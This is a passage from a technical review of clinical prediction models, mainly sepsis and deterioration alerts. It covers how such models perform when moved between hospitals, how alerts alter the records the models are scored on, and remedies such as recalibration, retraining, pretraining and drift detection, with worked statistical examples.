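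In-hospital mortality was 10.3% among the 5,065 patients with sepsis in the two years before the alert and 9.5% among the 1,152 in the five months after its introduction. Using a statistical model that allowed for the season, the number of patients and how ill they were, the researchers estimated that mortality would have been 11.4% without the alert. They therefore attributed a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) to the alert. Observed mortality fell by 0.8 points, and the other 1.1 points come from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen.

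Deaths fell by a statistically significant amount at the safety-net hospital but not at the other hospital. This doesn't establish that the alert worked better there, because similar true effects can produce a significant result at one hospital and a nonsignificant result at the other. Completion of the recommended sepsis treatment steps rose at both hospitals. The article does not relate the difference in deaths to the model's accuracy at each hospital.

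The study's definition of sepsis could also have affected the death rate. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff took a blood culture and gave at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If the alert led doctors to do both for patients with mild infections, it would have added survivors to the count and lowered the death rate without preventing any deaths.

The number of patients with sepsis rose from 7.2 a day before the alert to 7.9 a day after. If the roughly 110 extra patients were all mild cases who survived, the death rate among the others was 10.5%, slightly higher than before the alert. That assumption is extreme, since patients' organ failure scores and lactate levels were about the same in both periods, and the second period ran from December to April, when more infections are expected.

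### Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alert

The largest of these studies, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020), covered 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. It evaluated a logistic regression model that estimates every hour whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care in the next 12 hours. At the chosen threshold, the model identifies only 49% of the patients who do.

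The alerts went to nurses working remotely rather than to hospital staff. These nurses reviewed the record of each patient who reached the threshold and, if necessary, phoned a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examined the patient and contacted the doctor. The hospitals introduced the programme one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, so the researchers could compare patients who reached the threshold at hospitals already using it with those at hospitals still waiting for it.

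Among 15,487 stays with the programme, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of reaching the threshold, compared with 20.4% among 28,462 stays without it. After adjustment for patients' illnesses and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

The article also gives unadjusted death rates for each hospital. Six hospitals had more than 1,000 of these stays after they introduced the programme:

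| Order of introduction | Stays after introduction | Died within 30 days, before | Died within 30 days, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3,632 | 20% | 15% |
| 2nd | 2,191 | 24% | 19% |
| 3rd | 1,679 | 21% | 17% |
| 4th | 1,806 | 24% | 17% |
| 5th | 1,137 | 18% | 14% |
| 6th | 1,357 | 21% | 15% |

The rate also fell at the other 13 hospitals, by between 1 and 14 percentage points, but some of them had fewer than 100 stays with the programme, so chance could explain much of that range. The raw figures also exaggerate the benefit, because the death rate across all 19 hospitals fell by 23% before adjustment but 16% after it. The adjusted risk of death ranged from 0.9 to 1.5 times that at the first hospital. These ratios compare death rates between hospitals and don't show where the programme helped most.

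The results provide little evidence about moving a model to a new hospital, because Kaiser Permanente trained the model on records from its own hospitals, which all use the same record system and treat mostly insured patients.

It is also unclear how the programme saved lives. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically important differences in the treatments that patients received, and could not rule out a wider change in hospital culture. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits the way staff worked together as well as the software. Escobar and colleagues also cite two studies in which other deterioration alerts had less effect. In a smaller randomised trial, alerts shortened hospital stays but did not change deaths or transfers to intensive care. In the other study, an automated version of the National Early Warning Score did not change deaths or transfers, and nurses largely ignored it.

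### TREWS and a trial in Thailand

TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals in a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received any antibiotics. Boussina and colleagues report that deaths and organ failure were lower, and hospital stays shorter, when a clinician confirmed the alert.

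TREWS was running for all of these patients, so the comparison measures the value of responding to an alert more than the value of the model. The comparison also wasn't randomised, and doctors may have confirmed alerts more readily for patients with a clear infection, who might have done better anyway. The main result combines the five hospitals, so it does not show whether the benefit differed between them.

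*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts TREWS with Epic's model and attributes much of the difference to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS. It acknowledges that the two also differed in training data, definitions of sepsis and hospital support.

A more recent trial randomised groups of patients at one large Thai hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 68.4% of 256 patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when doctors had a machine learning alert, compared with 60.1% of 318 patients without one. The median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, although the model's AUROC was 0.93. Even an accurate alert can save little time where staff already give antibiotics quickly. At MetroHealth, a model with a much worse reputation saved about 40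 minutes, perhaps because patients there had been waiting three hours.

In the same review, only the non-randomised sepsis studies reported an effect on deaths. The randomised trials may have been too small to detect one, or the improvements in the non-randomised studies may have had causes other than the alerts.

### How an alert changes the record

When clinicians act on a model's alerts, they change the hospital's data. The inputs to Sepsis Watch include antibiotics, lactate results and whether staff took a given measurement in a given hour. Suppose an alert at 9:00 leads a doctor to order a lactate test and antibiotics. By 10:00 both are in the record, and the next score may rise even if the patient is no sicker.

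A lactate test may now be ordered only because an alert appeared, rather than because a doctor was worried. If so, the model itself has caused concept shift. The meaning of missing values can change in the same way, because an untested patient is now often one who never set off an alert.

The outcome studies suggest that the effect on patient records varies. At MetroHealth, the alert mainly changed when patients received antibiotics. About 70% received them whether or not staff could see the alert, but the median order came 0.6 hours after a visible alert and 1.4 hours after a hidden one. At the Kaiser Permanente hospitals, vital-sign measurements were similar with and without the programme. The rise in recorded sepsis in San Diego is consistent with a larger effect, but could have other causes.

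### When successful treatment makes a model look worse

Treatment can also prevent the outcome the model predicted. Feng and colleagues (2022) describe this as a basic problem in monitoring a model in use, because clinicians are more likely to give preventive treatment to patients with high scores.

In a hypothetical example, a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without alerts, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. When the hospital switches on the alerts, early treatment prevents 30 of the 60 cases, and nothing else changes.

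| | Alerts hidden | Alerts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| AUROC, using only flagged or not flagged | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The alerts have prevented 30 patients from deteriorating, but every measure of accuracy is worse. If treatment had prevented 55 of the 60 cases, 2.5% of patients in both groups would have deteriorated and the AUROC would have been 0.5, the same as guessing. A hospital that saw only the accuracy figures might switch off a highly effective alert.

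If a model's positive predictive value at a hospital falls from 30% to 15%, distribution shift may have made the model less suited to the hospital's patients, or staff may be responding to alerts well enough to prevent some of the predicted outcomes. The hospital can't tell which from accuracy alone.

Feng and colleagues warn that checking the model only on patients who received no preventive treatment can produce false signs that it has deteriorated. Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, and who goes untreated changes as clinicians' trust in the model changes. A hospital could instead hide the alerts for a random group of patients, as MetroHealth did, and measure accuracy in that group, but those patients would lose any benefit from the alerts.

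Retraining the model on the new data can make the problem worse. A retrained model would give patients like the 200 in the example a 15% risk, although their risk without early treatment is 30%. If their scores fell below the threshold, staff would stop treating them early and more of them would deteriorate again. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions, in which a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after retraining.

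### Harm from distribution shift or missing data

None of these studies measured how much benefit patients lose when a model becomes less accurate at a new hospital. Most compared care with and without an alert, and the TREWS study compared different responses to the same alert. Suppose an alert prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis at its source hospital, but only 4 at a target hospital where it misses many cases because laboratory results are missing. A large enough trial at each hospital would find a benefit, but neither trial would show that better data might have prevented another 6 deaths per 1,000 at the target hospital.

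Measuring that loss would take a different kind of trial. For example, researchers could randomly assign patients at the target hospital to alerts from the imported model or from one retrained on local records. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model designed to label a case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score when missing values or distribution shift make the data look unfamiliar. Another trial could compare COMPOSER with a version that always gives a score, but the San Diego study did not include that comparison.

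The studies at MetroHealth, in San Diego and at Kaiser Permanente report no patient injuries traced to distribution shift or missing data. Two of them looked for other kinds of harm. At MetroHealth, reviewers who read patients' charts without knowing their group found no unexpected events, and the alert did not lead to more *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause. At Kaiser Permanente, where extra attention to flagged patients might have left less for others, deaths did not rise among patients who never reached the threshold. In San Diego, Boussina and colleagues did not examine the effects of antibiotics on patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

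Such an injury would be hard to trace in any case. If a missing lactate result keeps a patient's score below the threshold, no alert appears and the patient gets the usual care. The model has harmed the patient only if staff watched less closely because there was no alert, and hospital records seldom show why a nurse did not check on a patient sooner.

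## Experiments on ways to restore accuracy

A hospital whose imported model performs poorly can adjust the scores, retrain the model or build its own. The choice depends largely on which data the hospital can get. Some remedies need only the model's input data for the hospital's own patients, while others also need those patients' outcomes. Several need patient records from the source hospital, which a company selling a model may have no right to share.

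| Remedy | What the target hospital supplies | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on many other hospitals | Nothing | Those hospitals' records |
| Reweighting | Inputs | The source hospital's records |
| New alert threshold | Scores, plus outcomes to check how many cases it catches | The model |
| Recalibration | Scores and outcomes | The model |
| Fine-tuning or retraining | Inputs and outcomes | The model, including its internal weights |
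| Pooling or aligning data | Inputs and outcomes | The source hospital's records |
| New local model | Inputs and outcomes, often from thousands of patients | Nothing |

### New thresholds and recalibration

Changing the alert threshold is the simplest remedy. A hospital can use past scores to pick the threshold that would have produced, say, 20 alerts a day. Picking one that catches 60% of sepsis cases also requires knowing which patients had sepsis.

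Recalibration changes the predicted risks. The hospital fits the line that Singh and colleagues used to measure the calibration slope, then uses it to correct each prediction. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different testing habits, A's model gave B's untested patients a risk of 2%, but 4.8% of them died. For tested patients, its 20% was correct. The line through those two points is

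corrected log-odds = −0.506 + 0.635 × (log-odds predicted by the model)

This leaves 20% unchanged and turns 2% into 4.8%. The AUROC at B stays at 0.57.

Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs far fewer patients than retraining. But it applies the same correction to everyone with the same predicted risk. One patient may have a predicted risk of 5% because her results were normal, and another because he had no results. If the model underestimates only his risk, recalibration can't raise his prediction without raising hers. Separate corrections for patients with and without a measurement might help, although separate uncertainty thresholds for those groups helped little within individual eICU hospitals.

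### Retraining, pooling and alignment for sepsis

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, by Tranchellini and colleagues, is the fullest comparison of ways to adapt a model. The study used 216,536 intensive care stays from Boston (MIMIC-IV), hospitals across the United States (eICU) and Bern (HiRID). The researchers trained three kinds of neural network to predict sepsis six hours ahead from 48 measurements and flags for missing values. They moved models in both directions between Bern and each American dataset, but not between the two American datasets, because they couldn't rule out that some hospitals appeared in both.

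They compared five strategies:

- Direct use leaves the imported model unchanged.
- Transfer learning starts from the imported model and continues training on local patients. Fine-tuning updates only the network's last layers, and retraining updates all of it.
- Local training starts from nothing and uses only local patients.
- Pooled training combines the source and target records into one training set.
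- Alignment also uses both sets of records, but adds a penalty if the network represents the two hospitals' patients differently.

For alignment, the network turns each record into an internal summary, which is a list of numbers, before predicting the outcome. Training then minimises

total loss = source error + target error + λ × (difference between the two hospitals' summaries)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two hospitals' monitors give different readings for the same condition, the penalty pushes the network towards summaries that ignore the difference. It could also remove useful information if one hospital's patients really are sicker.

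The researchers varied the amount of local data from 5% to 100% of the target's training set. The table gives AUROCs for the convolutional network, which transferred slightly better than the other two kinds of model.

| Source and target | Imported model, unchanged | Local model, 5% of data | Local, 10% | Local, 50% | Local, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Bern | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
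| eICU to Bern | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
| Bern to Boston | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Bern to eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

In Bern, 5% of the data was about 1,200 stays, only about 76 of them with sepsis, and a model trained on so few cases was barely better than guessing. With 10% of the data (about 2,400 stays in Bern and 5,100 in Boston), the local model roughly matched or beat the imported one.

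Adapting the imported model usually worked better than either. The best strategy changed with the number of local stays:

| Local stays | Highest average AUROC across the three networks |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by pooled training |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Alignment |
| More than 32,000 | Pooled training |

With the most data, local training did best on a measure based on the precision-recall curve, and retraining did best for the convolutional network. Fine-tuning consistently did worse. With at most a tenth of the local data, retraining and pooled training produced AUROCs up to 14% higher than those from fine-tuning or direct use. With 20% to 50% of the data, alignment outperformed retraining and fine-tuning by 3% to 8%.

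Fine-tuning probably did poorly because it left the early layers, which process the raw measurements, as they were at the source hospital. Many researchers use "fine-tuning" to mean updating the whole network, which is called retraining in this study. The result is therefore a reason to update every layer of an imported model, rather than to avoid adapting it.

The finding that a different method performs best above 32,000 stays is less certain than it looks. Bern had only 24,055 training stays, so every result in the largest group comes from a model moved from Bern to the United States. The source was therefore always the smallest dataset, which could have made alignment less useful regardless of the amount of local data. Tranchellini and colleagues also measured ranking but not calibration, and they did not study missing data separately.

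Even the "small" group is large for many hospitals. An intensive care unit with 500 stays a year would take 16 years to collect 8,000 stays. Alignment and pooling also require the source hospital's patient records. A hospital that buys a model can at most retrain it, if the vendor allows that.

A hospital with no usable outcome data can look for a model trained at many other hospitals. In the earlier transfers between the United States and Europe, such models avoided the worst results but usually did worse than local ones. Ploddi and colleagues describe an experiment that combined models from several American databases and tested the combination on another database left out of training. It ranked the new patients better but was still poorly calibrated.

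### Reweighting and psychiatric readmission

Reweighting needs no outcomes from the target hospital, but it works only if the problem is covariate shift. Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, tried it on 52,237 stays at four Boston hospitals. Their models predicted readmission within 30 days from age, sex, race, four kinds of diagnosis and length of stay. The average F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.661 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.616 at the others.

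To reweight, the researchers merged two hospitals' records and fitted a model that estimated which hospital each patient came from. Each source patient then counted in training according to

weight = P(target hospital | inputs) / (1 − P(target hospital | inputs))

Because the mix of patients differed between the hospitals, it was reasonable to try weighting source patients by profile. If two-thirds of the patients with a certain profile came from the target hospital, source patients with that profile counted twice as much as those whose profile was evenly split between source and target. Almost none of the results improved substantially, and some got worse.

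The fitted models suggest why. They imply the following changes in the odds of readmission for each ten extra days in hospital:

| Hospital | Readmitted within 30 days | Change in odds for ten extra days |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | 43.3% | −17% |
| Brigham and Women's | 32.9% | +14% |
| McLean | 28.3% | about 0 |
| Faulkner | 21.1% | +10% |

Longer stays predicted better outcomes at Massachusetts General but worse outcomes at two other hospitals, which is an example of concept shift. Reweighting changes how much each Massachusetts General patient counts in training, but the model still learns from these patients that longer stays are safer. Ren and colleagues suggest that unrecorded differences in severity, other illnesses or coding may be responsible. The problem arose even though all four hospitals are in the same region, belong to one health system and share a record database.

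The logistic regressions were also weak even on patients from the hospital where they were trained, with AUROCs of at most 0.6 at three of the four hospitals. This left little accuracy for reweighting to restore. The researchers conclude that each hospital needs its own model, but a random forest trained at McLean had almost the same AUROC at Massachusetts General as the one trained there. Reweighting also failed for the blood pressure model in *When Validation Fails*, where the link between inputs and outcome again seemed to differ between hospitals.

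### Models pretrained on large collections of records

Since a single hospital often has too few patients with a given outcome, researchers have tried first training a network on whole records. They turn each record into a sequence of codes, such as "albumin test ordered" or "moved out of the emergency department", and train the network to predict the next code, as a language model predicts the next word. They then use the network's internal summary of a patient as the input to a small model for each outcome.

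In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 122,251 intensive care patients from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC database. The models used the first 24 hours of data to predict 12 later events, including death, ventilation and low blood pressure. The table gives average AUROCs.

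| Model | Tested at its own health system | Tested at another |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 0.810 | 0.785 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 |

The pretrained network lost 0.025 when transferred, compared with 0.079 for boosted trees, but the comparison may have favoured the network. The researchers write that they fitted the small outcome models on "each respective training set", which suggests that the target system's own outcomes helped the transferred network. They describe no such help for the boosted trees. If the network did have this help, the result shows that the summaries transfer well, but not that a hospital could use the complete model without outcome data.

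Training on all three health systems raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.810 to 0.816. In a test of federated learning, each hospital trained a copy of the network on its own records and sent only the network's weights to a central server, which averaged them and returned them for another round. Within five to ten rounds, the shared network performed nearly as well as one trained on pooled records. It helped most where local data was scarce, and networks trained only on local data became competitive once they had about 3,000 patients.

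Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, also used a pretrained network, this one from Stanford, to predict how long patients would stay in a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They trained the final prediction models on Italian patients. The best of these explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay (on a logarithmic scale), but much of that variation was between departments. The median stay was 2 days in surgery and 22 in rehabilitation, so a model could do well overall by recognising the department. Within rehabilitation, the figure was 33%, compared with 36% for a model that counted the codes in each record. In oncology, the figures were 16% and 17%.

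Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, pretrained a network on records from more than 5 million patients in Taiwan and the United States. They tested it on Stanford patients, with 1 to 128 positive examples of each of six new diagnoses. It did better than an earlier network pretrained on millions of Stanford's own records.

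These results depended on translating codes before they were fed to the network. In the Chicago study, experts had mapped the three health systems' records to a common format. In Taiwan, one drug can have hundreds of billing codes, so Sun and colleagues used official conversion tables, then a large language model, then matching by similar wording, and left any remaining codes unchanged. In Pavia, the researchers could match 98% of diagnosis codes to the Stanford network's vocabulary, but only 69% of laboratory codes and 36% of drug codes. An unmatched drug is missing from the network's input even though a nurse gave and recorded it, so pretraining can itself create missingness shift.

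Language models can reduce the dependence on exact codes by reading the codes' descriptions. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, represented each code by combining its description with those of the broader categories above it. Type 2 diabetes with kidney complications thus shares part of its representation with other forms of diabetes, which helps if one hospital uses a code that another rarely does. They report that representations differed less between eICU hospitals than with an ordinary medical language model, though this doesn't guarantee more accurate predictions.

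Free text may transfer more easily for some tasks. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026), a classifier that identified self-harm from triage notes had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.816 at a new hospital, compared with 0.824 after local training. But it recognised something a nurse had just described, and that task is easier to transfer than a forecast that depends on later care.

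None of these studies tested whether pretraining removes the dependence on local testing habits. The sequences in the Chicago study include laboratory orders as well as results, so the network can learn when doctors order tests and what those orders imply. A test of this dependence would keep the same patients and change only the orders, as the deletion experiments did for simpler models.

### Drift detectors, false alarms and missed shifts

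A hospital that cannot repair a model may still want a warning that its data have changed. Two kinds of drift detector can provide one without data on patients' outcomes. The detector in the Toronto study compared a model's predictions for two groups of patients. The other kind trains a second model to tell recent patients from those in the training data. If the second model does better than chance on records it has not seen, the groups differ.

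A shift detector's sensitivity depends on the kind of shift. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated shifts in 130,486 photographs of the retina. With 500 images to train the detector and 500 to test it, they detected a change in image quality, or in the share of patients with other illnesses, every time. When the new images were worse than any in the original data, about 150 images were enough. Even with 30,000 training images, the detector found a change to patients of only one sex just 79% of the time.

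How easily a detector finds a shift is a poor guide to how much harm the shift does. The model that graded the retinas had the same sensitivity for women and men (66%), so missing a shift in the ratio of women to men would have mattered little. The detector raised an alarm when more patients had other illnesses, although the model's sensitivity was higher in those patients.

Koch and colleagues found that their detectors raised false alarms at about the chosen rate. But a hospital that tests 48 inputs separately, each with a 5% false alarm rate, should expect an average of 2.4 false alarms per check unless it corrects for the number of tests.

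Large samples add another problem, because they make trivial differences statistically significant. Tranchellini and colleagues compared their three datasets in two ways:

| Datasets | Measurements with significant differences on all four statistics | Measurements with medium or large differences |
|---|---|---|
| Boston and eICU | 29 of 48 | 7 |
| Boston and Bern | 18 of 48 | 18 |
| eICU and Bern | 19 of 48 | 16 |

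The two American datasets have the smallest differences of any pair, yet those differences are the most statistically significant. A detector based on significance alone would therefore have given its strongest warning about the smallest shift.

A shift is harder to fix when the inputs stay the same and only the risk associated with them changes, because a detector that looks only at inputs cannot find it. This might happen when a hospital starts treating infections sooner.

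Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend combining automatic checks, staff who watch for planned changes, and reports from clinicians. Someone who knew that a hospital was about to replace its record software could remap the model's inputs beforehand. Davis and colleagues warn that automatic checks can trigger clinically unimportant updates, and that hospitals can't correct some shifts until they have collected enough new data. Watching for planned changes also takes a lot of expert time.

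### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Other methods estimate how accurate a model will be at a hospital before anyone there has outcome data. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, also deal with a complication at the source hospital, where some outcomes are unknown because doctors didn't order the test that would reveal them. Each tested source patient's prediction error receives the weight

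(how common such patients are at the target / how common they are at the source) × (1 / chance that the source tests such patients)

Suppose the source hospital has 80 younger and 20 older patients. The model's average error is 0.1 for younger patients and 0.3 for older ones. The source hospital tests 40 of its younger patients and 5 of its older ones. Half of the target hospital's patients are older.

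| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at the source | 40 | 5 |
| Average error | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Adjustment for the target's mix | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Adjustment for testing | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 1 / 0.25 = 4 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 10 |

The average error among tested patients is 0.12. The weighted estimate for the target is (40 × 1.25 × 0.1 + 5 × 10 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.20, which is correct. But three-quarters of it comes from five patients, so one unusual patient among them could change it a lot. Ulichney and Coston make the estimate more stable by combining the weights with a model that predicts the error from the inputs.

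Researchers trained a model at one eICU hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. They first simulated the outcomes and which patients were tested, so that they knew the true error. Their method, which corrects for both distribution shift and missing data, had less bias at these hospitals than methods that correct for only one. They then used real laboratory results, such as raised BNP. At two of the hospitals, the estimated error for BNP was well above the error at the source hospital. They couldn't check the estimates based on real results because untested patients had no result.

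The method assumes that the risk for given inputs is the same at both hospitals and that doctors' testing depends only on recorded inputs. In simulations, the estimates became more biased the further either assumption was violated. A hospital can't confirm either assumption from the data the method uses. Such an estimate could have been badly wrong for the psychiatric readmission models, because the effect of a long stay reversed between hospitals.

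### Models that decline to predict

Some models withhold predictions they are likely to get wrong. COMPOSER, the sepsis model in the San Diego study, does this for patients whose data look unfamiliar. Other models withhold predictions when their confidence is low. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* tested a gate that combined confidence with two other measures, using patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU. The gate made exactly the same decisions as withholding the least confident predictions, because the other two measures were averages for each model and so couldn't change the order of its patients.

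In that study, confidence was the larger of the predicted risk and 1 minus that risk. A predicted 2% risk of death thus has a confidence of 98%, and a predicted 45% risk has a confidence of 55%. If the outcome is rare, withholding low-confidence predictions will tend to leave out the higher-risk patients, who most need attention.

The gate can also miss errors caused by missing data. In the two-hospital example, the model from A underestimates risk for B's untested patients, and these underestimates are also its most confident predictions, so the gate would accept them all.

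A gate based on missing values would catch those patients, but it can leave many patients without a prediction. Discarding early scores without a blood count left Epic's second sepsis model with no valid early score for 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. A hospital with sparser records would lose more predictions, so its patients would benefit less from the model even if all the remaining predictions were accurate.

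### Repeated local validation and the size of the hospital

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should stop relying on external validation as the final test of a model. An external test covers one population at one time, and researchers often choose its data because they are easy to get, as the heavy reliance on MIMIC and eICU suggests. AUROC is also of little use for judging whether a model improves decisions.

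Youssef and colleagues doubt that models whose inputs reflect how a hospital delivers care should work everywhere. They would question how a readmission model could perform equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, then run it on current patients without issuing alerts and adjust it if necessary. After switching on the alerts, the hospital would repeat the test regularly. Software companies already maintain their models in a similar way.

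The main objection is that small hospitals lack the patients and staff. Davis and colleagues call for advice suited to local resources so that patients at small community hospitals also benefit. Independent hospitals already test their models less often than hospitals that belong to a group.

The shortage of patients is easy to quantify. If patients without the outcome greatly outnumber those with it, a standard approximation for the variance of a measured AUROC of A is

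variance = A² × (1 − A) / [(1 + A) × number of patients with the outcome]

Suppose a sepsis model has an AUROC of 0.80 elsewhere, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If 2% of visits involve sepsis, it needs:

| AUROC falls to | Patients with sepsis needed | Time at 7,000 visits a year | Time at 100,000 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 47 | 4 months | 9 days |
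| 0.75 | 184 | 16 months | 5 weeks |
| 0.78 | 1,120 | 8 years | 7 months |

These figures leave out any uncertainty in the original 0.80. A hospital that compares its model's current performance with the model's earlier performance there needs about twice as many patients with sepsis in each period. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, 12 monthly checks on new patients have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

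A small hospital can check overall calibration sooner. If the model predicts 140 sepsis cases in a year and 175 occur, the excess is about three times what chance would typically produce. The hospital could then correct the average predicted risk without knowing whether the model ranks patients less accurately than before.

Problems that affect only some patients take much longer to find. If a tenth of the sepsis cases at the smaller hospital are in patients without an early blood count, detecting a fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75 in that group would take about 13 years.
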